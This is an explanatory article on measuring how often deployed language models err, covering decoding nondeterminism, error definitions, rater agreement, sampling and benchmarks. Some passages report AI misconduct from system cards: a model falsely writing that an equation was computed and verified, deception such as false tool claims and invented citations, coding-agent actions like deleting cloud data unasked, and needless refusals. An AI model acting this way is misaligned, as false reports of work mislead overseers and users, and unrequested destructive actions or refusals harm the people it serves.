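# Measuring how often deployed language models fail and how many users are affected

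## Why a language model's reliability has to be measured from its outputs

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment. Software then picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Users interact with a larger system that includes the model, its instructions, tools, filters and serving software. This system can answer a question well one day and badly the next, even if nobody has changed it. To find out how often it fails, someone has to collect outputs, compare them with a standard written beforehand and count the errors, which are the outputs that break the standard. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the total count of a stated unit, such as claims, responses, conversations or tasks.

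Two million people use a hypothetical medicines-information assistant each week. They send it 10 million messages, asking whether they can take two drugs together, what to do about a missed dose, or whether to take a tablet with food. Each message gets one reply, and most of the replies are sound. The company that runs the assistant wants to know how many are not, but it cannot look the number up anywhere.

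### One token at a time

Engineers call the fragments tokens; a token is a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores, written z, into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose the assistant has written "Take each tablet with" and only three continuations are possible, with invented logits of 2, 1 and 0.

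| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| food | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| milk | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Milk hinders the absorption of some antibiotics, so for those medicines the third continuation, "milk", is an error. The model produces it about once in eleven attempts at temperature 1 and about once in sixty at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so engineers define that setting as always taking the token with the highest logit, which they call greedy decoding. "Milk" then never appears, because another token has a higher logit. A low temperature makes the output more consistent but not necessarily correct. If "milk" had the highest logit, greedy decoding would produce the error every time.

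Not everyone can choose the temperature. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature sent by programmers who use it through OpenRouter, according to that company's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but Anthropic warned on an older documentation page that even at temperature 0.0 results "will not be fully deterministic". This is because computers store fractions to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Each logit is computed from many long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change its last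 digits.

The order changes because servers process many users' requests together, in a batch, to keep their graphics processors (GPUs) busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the chip must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request. If the request is alone, the chip splits the work between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, both units already have enough work, so one of them adds all four numbers in sequence, and the user can't tell which method was used.

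A model's answers to the same question probably vary because the server processes the question alongside different requests. Many accounts instead blame parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order, as *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does. Thinking Machines quotes that explanation and disputes it, pointing out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and return identical bits each time. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) agrees that the operations that turn text into logits do not depend on which thread finishes first. On this account, which looks better supported, a server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would respond identically both times.

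A model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Responses diverge quickly after a difference like this because each token depends on the ones before it.

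Both birthplaces are correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes a change in the text from a change in the task result, and only a change in the result can alter an error rate.

Changing the hardware or batch size sometimes changes a model's results. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups in a common 16-bit number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the spread disappeared. The 9.15-point figure is partly due to the small number of problems, as the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points on a set of 500. In one example, the outputs of two set-ups diverged at a single word. The first set-up gave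 "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the first chose "know" and the second chose "have".

Software affects a model's outputs as well as hardware. Verma cites a survey in which one model's scores on school mathematics differed by up to 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs on the same hardware, though part of that gap came from default settings that engineers could correct. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different greedy outputs from the same chip by switching between two 16-bit number formats. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, the choice of components can depend on the other requests in the batch.

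### How large the numerical noise is

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues examined token probabilities instead of the finished text. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three kinds of Nvidia GPU and one from Huawei, with each test question in a batch with 1 to 15 others. They repeated every configuration 50 times and recorded how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens changed until the texts diverged.

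About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. Most of the movement was in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with batch size. The choice of model or chip made little difference. The softmax formula explains this pattern. The logits shift by similar amounts everywhere, but a shift noticeably changes the probabilities only when more than one token is likely. With two possible tokens, adding 0.1 to one logit raises that token's probability from 50% to 52.5%, or from 99% to 99.1%.

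Fu and colleagues expect this noise to affect text at ordinary temperatures too, which is probably right for individual replies. But the random choice of tokens should affect an error rate far more than the noise does. A token with a probability of 50% is already missing from half the replies, and raising its probability to 52% changes little. Fu and colleagues tested one GPU at a time with short English questions, so larger installations may be noisier.

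Engineers can remove the batch effect by fixing the order of every sum. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, but in a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now include the method. Gond and colleagues found that on SGLang, a single request for deterministic output slowed a batch of eleven from 931 to 415 tokens a second. They suspect this slowdown is why operators mostly keep the mode for debugging and verification.

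Later designs have less overhead. Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way and then, only for requests that need it, replay it in a fixed order to catch discrepancies. Zhao and colleagues pad the batches to a constant size while the model generates its reply, which gave 15 to 324% more throughput than fixing the order of the sums. Their method guarantees consistent results only while the hardware, software version and number format stay the same. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences altogether and reports bit-identical logits on two processor families. New code can bring the problem back. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) checked 83 GPU programs written by AI agents and found that 19 gave batch-dependent results.

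### What the code and the weights leave out

Even if the assistant's engineers removed all of this variation, so that each exact message always got the same reply, the company would still not know its error rate, because people keep sending messages that nobody has sent before.

Reading a language model's code does not reveal how often the model fails, because the code is mostly multiplication and addition. What a model can say about warfarin depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and no single weight is a rule about warfarin that a pharmacist could check. Researchers can trace some of a model's internal mechanisms, but they cannot calculate from them how many of its answers will be wrong.

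If a conventional dose calculator uses the wrong constant, a programmer who can reproduce the fault can find the line, correct it and add a test that will catch the mistake if it returns. When a language model itself produces a wrong dose, there is usually no such line to correct, and a second attempt may produce the right one. The difference is one of degree, because ordinary software also depends on timing, load and the machine it runs on. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) mention in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that the automatic judge of the programming site LeetCode can give identical code different verdicts, because whether the code meets the time limit depends on how fast it happens to run. Software teams were also monitoring released programs long before generative AI, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a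 report for the US standards institute NIST. Some failures of AI systems are ordinary bugs, such as the serving faults that have degraded Claude's answers.

A single passed test is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that gets a question wrong one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test of it. Zhou and colleagues gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each under each of two sets of instructions, mostly at a low temperature of 0.3. On average, about 20% of the problems had mixed results over the five runs, so a single pass on those was partly luck. On the other 80%, one run would have given the same result as five, though that result applies only to the problem tested. In their data, the choice of problems contributed more to the uncertainty of a score than randomness between runs did, which limits how much repeated runs can improve the estimate.

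### A rate, a sample and an interval

An error rate is therefore a probability over two things at once: which input arrives, and which output the system happens to produce for it. If q(x) is the share of messages that have content x, and p(x) is the chance that the system errs on x, then the overall rate is

p = Σ_x q(x) · p(x)

If 90% of the messages sent to the assistant are routine and it gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 10% concern drug interactions and it gets 11% of those wrong, its overall error rate is 0.9% + 1.1% = 2%. If a news story about a dangerous combination then doubles the share of interaction questions, the rate rises to 0.8% + 2.2% = 3%, even though the model's weights and code haven't changed. The error rate depends partly on what users ask, which no one can learn by inspecting the model.

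The company cannot read all 10 million of the week's replies, which at two minutes each would occupy more than 8,000 full-time reviewers. It can instead draw a sample of, say, 1,000 replies, giving every reply the same chance of selection. If reviewers find errors in 20 of them, the company can estimate the true error rate at 2%, but another sample of 1,000 might have contained 14 replies with errors, or 27.

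A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. For 20 errors in 1,000, a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, or from 130,000 to 310,000 bad replies in the week. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. Checking four times as many replies would roughly halve the interval's width. However, a larger sample does not correct for reviewers who overlook errors or a selection that leaves out the messages people send at night, so a narrow interval can still miss the true rate.

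### The operator's questions

A company has to define what counts as an error before it can measure how often errors occur. A reply might give the correct dose of a drug but omit a warning about alcohol, and two pharmacists may disagree about whether that meets the standard. Using a second model to grade the replies costs less than paying pharmacists, but that model will also miss certain kinds of errors.

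Some errors are too rare for an ordinary sample to catch reliably. If the assistant sends ten million replies a week and recommends ten times the proper dose once in a million replies, it makes that error about ten times a week, but a random sample of 1,000 replies has roughly one chance in a thousand of containing a case. The company will also want to know how often a new model would fail before releasing it, and whether the failure rate has changed afterwards. A patients' association with the same concerns would have to investigate them without access to the logs.

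At a 2% error rate, 200,000 replies a week are wrong. They might reach 200,000 different users, a tenth of the total, or far fewer if the errors repeatedly affect people who take several medicines and ask about them every day. We can't tell from the replies alone how many of those users act on what they read.

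## Defining an error and choosing what to count

The 2% error rate in the medicines example depends on what the reviewers agreed to call an error. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a user to take ibuprofen with food but adds that the tablets are white, when that brand's tablets are pink. One reviewer flags the reply and another lets it pass. If the company settles such cases as they arise, its reviewers may apply a different standard in April than in March, and nobody will know whether a change in the rate came from the assistant or the reviewers. The company therefore needs a written standard that covers such cases and ranks their severity, and it also has to choose a unit for counting errors.

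### Kinds of failure

A false claim is the most familiar failure, and AI developers often call it a hallucination. An unsupported claim is one made without good grounds, such as a side-effect rate with an invented citation. It may be true, so reviewers who check only the facts can miss it. A reply can also be unsafe even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a user might mention symptoms of an overdose while asking about tomorrow's tablet, and the reply might answer the question accurately but fail to address the symptoms.

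Needless refusals are errors too. A company that counted only unsafe replies could get a perfect score with an assistant that refused every question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests of a new model, plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. The evaluations also cover excessive caveats.

False reports of finished work matter most when a model carries out tasks for people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that someone had computed and verified an equation. Nobody had, and the script behind the result just assigned the known answer. A reviewer who compared the draft with a textbook might have found nothing wrong, because the false claim was about the work done, not the mathematics. To catch this kind of error, reviewers need a log of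 what the model did.

A total that combines several kinds of error is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-5.2 a deception rate of 1.6% in production traffic (users' real conversations with a released system), compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. "Deception" includes false statements about tools, invented facts and citations, and answers more confident than the model's own reasoning. The 1.6% would include both a user who received an invented citation and one who waited for background work that never began, though engineers would probably need to fix the two problems differently.

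### Severity and borderline cases

OpenAI grades the misbehaviour of its coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's wishes. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 past internal coding tasks. An automated monitor rated 13.62% of them at level 1 or 2 and 34 of them, or 0.063%, at level 3 or above. The first share is more than 200 times the second, so an error rate for that agent means little without the cut-off used.

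This scale would suit the medicines assistant badly because it depends on what users would object to and what the model was trying to do. A user who receives a wrong dose may not notice the error, and the dose is equally dangerous whatever the model's aim. A medical scale should rank errors by how much they could harm a person who followed the reply.

Some cases are hard to classify even with a good scale. In one of its deception tests, OpenAI removes the images from questions about charts and checks whether the model answers anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of the time under strict format instructions, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time under lenient ones. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered about 34% of the time in both conditions. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's result to a conflict between following the user's instructions and declining to answer. Counting the integer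 as an error still seems right, because a user who asked for a number and got one can't tell that the model had no chart to read.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking had a deception rate of 25.6% on impossible coding tasks, up from 17.6% for its predecessor. In some of these tasks, the request did not match the existing code, and the model tended to write the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI calls "arguably benign". A team that agreed would have to exclude such attempts before counting, because excluding them afterwards would look like an excuse.

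### How to treat "I don't know"

When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can guess or decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result | GPT-5 Thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the newer model, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Accuracy rewards guessing because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while a model that says "I don't know" has none.

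A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" scores zero. A guess that has probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − λ(1 − p)

A guess has an expected score above zero only if p, its chance of being right, is greater than λ / (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any guess that might be right is worth making. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 Thinking mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. OpenAI recommends penalising confident errors more than uncertainty and giving partial credit for expressing doubt appropriately. It wants the main benchmarks scored this way, arguing that adding a few separate tests will have little effect while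 the popular scoreboards still give credit for lucky guesses.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. GPT-5 Thinking mini was wrong on 26% of all questions, but it attempted only 48% of them, so 54% of its attempts were wrong, compared with 76% of o4-mini's. The newer model was more accurate when it answered, but much of its advantage came from not answering.

For the medicines assistant, "I don't know" is the right reply when no reliable source has the answer, but a needless refusal when the answer is on the first page of the patient leaflet. The company should therefore judge each "I don't know" against what the assistant could have found out, and publish the share of such replies next to the error rate.

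### Claims, responses and longer units

Reviewers can split a reply into separate factual claims and check each one, or they can judge the reply as a whole. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and a grading model with web access. OpenAI charted these results for four models in August 2025, with browsing switched on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
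|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking's two rates are nearly equal, but they measure different things. Its average response contained about 7.5 claims, of which 0.3 were incorrect. If incorrect claims were scattered independently, the share of responses with at least one would be

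1 − (1 − 0.045)^7.5 ≈ 29%

The published 4.8% is much lower, partly because OpenAI counted minor and major errors in the claim rate but only major ones in the response rate. Errors may also cluster, with several in one response and none in the next. The two published rates are not enough to separate these effects.

A model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to make an error in a response. GPT-4o had a slightly higher rate of incorrect claims than o3, but a lower share of its responses contained a major error. This may be because it made about one fewer claim per response, though the gaps are small enough that chance or a different mix of minor and major errors could be responsible. The effect can be much larger. For example, a terse version of the medicines assistant might make 3 claims per reply and get 3% of them wrong, while a fuller version makes 10 and gets 1.5% wrong. If the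 errors are independent, 8.7% of the terse replies contain one, against 14.0% of the fuller ones. The terse version has the lower error rate per reply even though each of its claims is twice as likely to be false. It may also omit a warning that the user needs, which neither way of counting would detect because a missing warning is not a claim.

Some tests favour long answers instead. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, awards points for items on a checklist, and a longer answer can cover more items. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI now deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, this deduction lowers GPT-5.1's score from 48.0 to 39.6.

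Later error rates are hard to compare with the August 2025 figures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), published in December, implies that 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained an error when it could search the web, against 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Without search, the rates were 12.0% and 12.7%. The announcement does not limit the count to major errors, so the 6.1% does not show that GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-5 Thinking, whose rate was 4.8%. The GPT-5.2 system card charts the rates of incorrect claims and of responses with a major error. According to the website Aigazine, these are 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. If Aigazine read the charts correctly, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims fell by three-quarters in four months while its rate of responses with a major error rose by half, which suggests that the measurement had changed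 more than the model. The card also gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in five subject areas, which include law and finance but not medicine.

OpenAI's 2026 factuality results mostly come from hard prompts. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates are roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of these prompts, one of which consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the underlying error rates do not reflect how often errors occur in production. They show which model is better on difficult questions, but a company could not multiply them by its weekly traffic to estimate how many errors its users encounter.

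The measured size of an improvement depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. GPT-5.4 may have made more claims per response, or it may have removed errors mainly from responses that still contained others. GPT-5 Thinking's improvement over o3 was instead larger per response, with 65% fewer incorrect claims and 78% fewer responses containing a major error.

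For some failures, a single response is too small a unit. OpenAI notes that when a conversation hints at self-harm or violence, the danger typically becomes clear only from the exchange as a whole. Reviewers have to read the whole conversation to judge whether the model should have noticed. With an agent that books appointments or writes software, the natural unit is the task, because ten correct steps are of little use if the agent then falsely reports that it has finished. Counting users shows how many people a problem affects, and the result can differ greatly from a count of messages. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

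### When experts disagree

Even with a written standard, qualified people sometimes judge the same reply differently. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. OpenAI had written detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, and the clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time.

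Suppose two clinicians each flag 30% of a set of replies as errors and agree on 74% of the replies. They disagree on the other 26%, so each flags 13% that the other passes, and both flag 17%. The error rate is 17% if both must flag a reply, 43% if one flag is enough, and 30% by either clinician's count alone, and a larger sample would not remove these differences.

Some of the agreement is also due to chance. Two people who each flagged 30% of the replies at random would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 74% observed agreement, kappa is (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

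Raw agreement is even less informative when errors are rare. If two pharmacists each flag 2% of the medicines assistant's replies and never flag the same one, they still agree on 96% of all replies. The company should look at the overlap among the flagged replies. If half of each pharmacist's flags are shared, they both flag the same 1% of replies, and at least one of them flags 3%. The company would then count 100,000 errors a week if it required both flags, or 300,000 if it required only one.

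Some disagreements can be resolved by looking up the answer. If two pharmacists disagree because one misremembers a maximum dose, they can check the leaflet. Many of the disagreements in OpenAI's GPT-5 factuality test may have been of this kind. People agreed with the grading model on 75% of claims, and OpenAI found on inspection that the model tended to catch more of the errors than people did. But clinicians may read everything carefully and still disagree about how directly a reply should challenge a frightened person's delusion, and they can't resolve that by checking a reference book.

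For judgements like these, a "true" error rate can only mean the rate a particular panel would find if it applied a particular standard and voting rule to every reply. Another panel could find a different rate without making a mistake. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because a panel that is strict with one model will usually be strict with the other. OpenAI reports that experts in the mental-health reviews found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Differences in strictness alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large.

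### A standard for the medicines assistant

The company in the invented example chooses the reply as its main unit, because a user reads and acts on a whole reply. For each reply, its reviewers have the preceding conversation, the official leaflet for each medicine, a reference book for pharmacists and the log of what the assistant looked up. A reply counts as an error if it fits any row of this table.

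| Kind of error | Test |
|---|---|
| False claim | The reply contradicts the leaflet or the reference book |
| Unsupported claim | The reply presents as settled something that neither source supports |
| Unsafe reply | The reply omits a warning essential to the question, or misses signs that the user needs urgent care |
| Needless refusal | The assistant declines or answers "I don't know" when either source has a safe answer |
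| False report of work | The assistant tells the user that it checked something, and the log shows no such check |

Reviewers then choose a severity level by asking what could happen to a user who followed the reply. Level 1 means no likely physical harm, such as when the reply gives the wrong tablet colour. Level 2 means temporary harm or a less effective treatment, such as when someone takes certain antibiotics with milk. Level 3 means possible lasting injury or death, such as when someone takes ten times the proper dose. A reply with several errors counts once, at the level of its most severe error.

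The standard also settles some borderline cases in advance. Leaving out an essential warning is an error even if the user asked for a one-word answer. "I don't know" is correct if neither source has the answer, provided the assistant suggests asking a pharmacist. Two pharmacists judge each reply separately, and a third decides when they disagree. The company keeps all the original verdicts so it can report the disagreement. If it rewrites a rule, it regrades a set of old replies under both versions before comparing results across months.

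The earlier sample of 1,000 replies has the same 20 errors under this standard. Fourteen replies contain a false or unsupported claim, four omit an essential warning and two are needless refusals. Of the sample's 6,000 claims, 21 are false or unsupported, so the claim-level rate is 0.35%. This rate excludes the missing warnings and the refusals. Fifteen of the errors are at severity level 1 and five are at level 2, equivalent to about 150,000 and 50,000 replies a week. None is at level 3, as expected for such rare errors in a sample this small.

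## Choosing which outputs to check

The pharmacists checked 1,000 randomly drawn replies and found errors in 20. If they had instead checked 1,000 replies that users had complained about, they might have found errors in hundreds. In 1,000 replies to exam questions from a pharmacy course, they might have found errors in five. All three counts could be accurate, but only the count from the random draw can be used directly to estimate how many of the week's 10 million replies contained errors.

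| Source of outputs | What it can estimate | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of production traffic | How often the system fails in the conversations that the logs cover | Nobody has to guess what users ask or where the system fails | It contains few rare errors |
| Fixed benchmark | Accuracy on those questions and, less precisely, on similar ones | It is cheap, repeatable and the same for every model | Users ask a different mix of questions |
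| Deliberately hard cases | How well models cope with difficult requests | It yields many failures to study | Its error rates are far above those in production |
| Conversations that users flagged | Whether a new model repeats known errors | It can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for | It depends on who complains |

### Random samples of production traffic

Without random selection, the pharmacists could infer almost nothing about the rest of the replies from the 1,000 they checked. They found 20 bad replies and 980 sound ones, so the week's total could in principle be anything from 20 to 9,999,020 errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls such limits "identification bounds". A confidence interval is much narrower because it relies on the random selection.

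The company also has to decide whether to sample conversations first or sample messages directly. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) randomly drew about 1.1 million conversations and then one message from each. A message in a 20-message conversation was therefore a twentieth as likely to be chosen as the only message in a conversation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave every eligible user message the same chance, so long conversations contributed more messages.

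The two methods give different error rates if long conversations go worse than short ones. That seems to have happened with a coding assistant at Google. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that conversations in which developers sounded frustrated averaged about 10 turns, compared with about 4 for neutral ones. An analyst who has one message per conversation can still estimate an error rate per message by weighting each message by the length of its conversation.

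### Oversampling the dosage questions

Reviewers who check a simple random sample spend most of their time on easy questions. Suppose 5% of the messages to the medicines assistant are about doses. A random sample of 1,000 replies would include only about 50 about doses, although a wrong dose is one of the most dangerous errors the assistant can make. The company can instead divide the traffic into groups, or strata, and draw a random sample from each. For example, it could check 500 replies about doses and 500 others.

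| | Dosage questions | Other questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the week | 500,000 | 9,500,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Replies checked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Error rate in the stratum | 10% | 1.6% | |
| Replies that each checked reply represents | 1,000 | 19,000 | |
| Estimated errors in the week | 50,000 | 152,000 | 202,000 |

Dividing 58 errors by 1,000 replies gives 5.8%, or 580,000 bad replies a week. This is almost three times too high, because dosage questions make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic. The correct estimate weights each stratum's error rate, p_h, by its share of the traffic, W_h:

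p = Σ_h W_h · p_h = 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1.6% = 2.02%

The unweighted rate can also create a false trend. If the assistant hasn't changed but the company checks 300 dosage replies and 700 others the next month, reviewers will find about 30 errors in the first group and 11 in the second. The unweighted rate falls from 5.8% to 4.1%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the engineers have improved the assistant.

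The company would probably sort the messages with a program, which would misfile some of them. These errors would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it. Both *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* and *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) derive the lack of bias from random selection within each stratum and weights that match the strata's true sizes, so it holds however crude the sorting is.

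Checking 500 dosage replies gives the company a good estimate of the dosage error rate, but it makes the overall estimate less precise. If the company only needs the overall rate, the best split is Neyman allocation, one of the methods in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024). Each stratum's sample is proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so the company would check about 110 dosage replies and 890 others.

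Sampling by strata is a special case of a method in which every output can have its own chance of selection and reviewers divide each result by that chance afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a safety model. Across three policy areas, the share of violations was 6 to 11 times as high in samples that used the risk score as in samples based on views alone.

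Every item needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for items that could never be selected. Pinterest therefore adds a small constant to each risk score. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making the risk score much less accurate left the estimate nearly unbiased but widened its confidence interval by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the interval, which became 2.9 times as wide when they raised the score to the fourth power as when they used it unchanged.

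A single error in an output with a very large weight can change the estimate substantially. In the medicines example, one more error among the "other" replies would add 19,000 to the weekly estimate. Pinterest monitors this problem with Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each checked item. For that example's 1,000 checked replies, it is about 550, which suggests that the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 550 equally weighted replies.

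### Who is missing from the logs

Even a perfectly random sample covers only the conversations that a company keeps and may use. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and business and education plans. Williams and colleagues also left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own employees, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. They describe their results as most representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic".

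The missing conversations may well differ from the rest. A user who photographs a handwritten prescription gives the medicines assistant a harder task than one who types the drug's name, and someone who chooses a temporary chat may be asking about an overdose. Suppose a fifth of all messages are missing from the logs, and the assistant gets 6% of those wrong compared with 2% of the others. The true error rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%, but an estimate from the logs would be 2%. The company should at least publish the share of its traffic that the estimate covers.

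Privacy rules also limit what reviewers can see. Chatterji and colleagues did not read any users' messages. Software removed personal details, language models sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers worked with the categories. They compared the models' sorting with human judgement on a public set of chatbot conversations, so they could only infer how accurate the sorting was on private messages. For data on users' occupations, an outside partner approved only results that covered at least 100 users. A similar rule at the medicines company would hide an error that affected the 60 people taking a rare drug.

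Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude through a similar tool. Privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, so they could not follow a user across conversations. Similar restrictions would hamper pharmacists, who can't judge a child's dose if the software has removed the child's age, or notice that the same parent asked about a second medicine the day before if they see only one conversation.

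### Benchmarks and the questions they stand for

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually with known answers. Engineers can run one overnight without using users' data and test every version of a model on the same questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. NIST adds that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

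One score can answer two different questions, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate for NIST. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the questions in the set. If p_i is its chance of answering question i correctly, benchmark accuracy on n questions is

(1/n) · Σ_i p_i

Generalized accuracy is the average of p over all the similar questions that the benchmark's writers could have included. The n questions are a sample of these, so the choice of questions adds to the uncertainty.

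Suppose the company writes 200 questions about medicines, and the assistant gives the same 190 correct answers on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 95%. But 200 other questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, and a 95% confidence interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 91% to 97%. The company could narrow that interval by adding questions, but not by running the same ones again.

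Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who wants to know which model is better at the kind of question in a benchmark should compare generalized accuracy. Many evaluators calculate uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST considers this valid for generalized accuracy, but it makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide.

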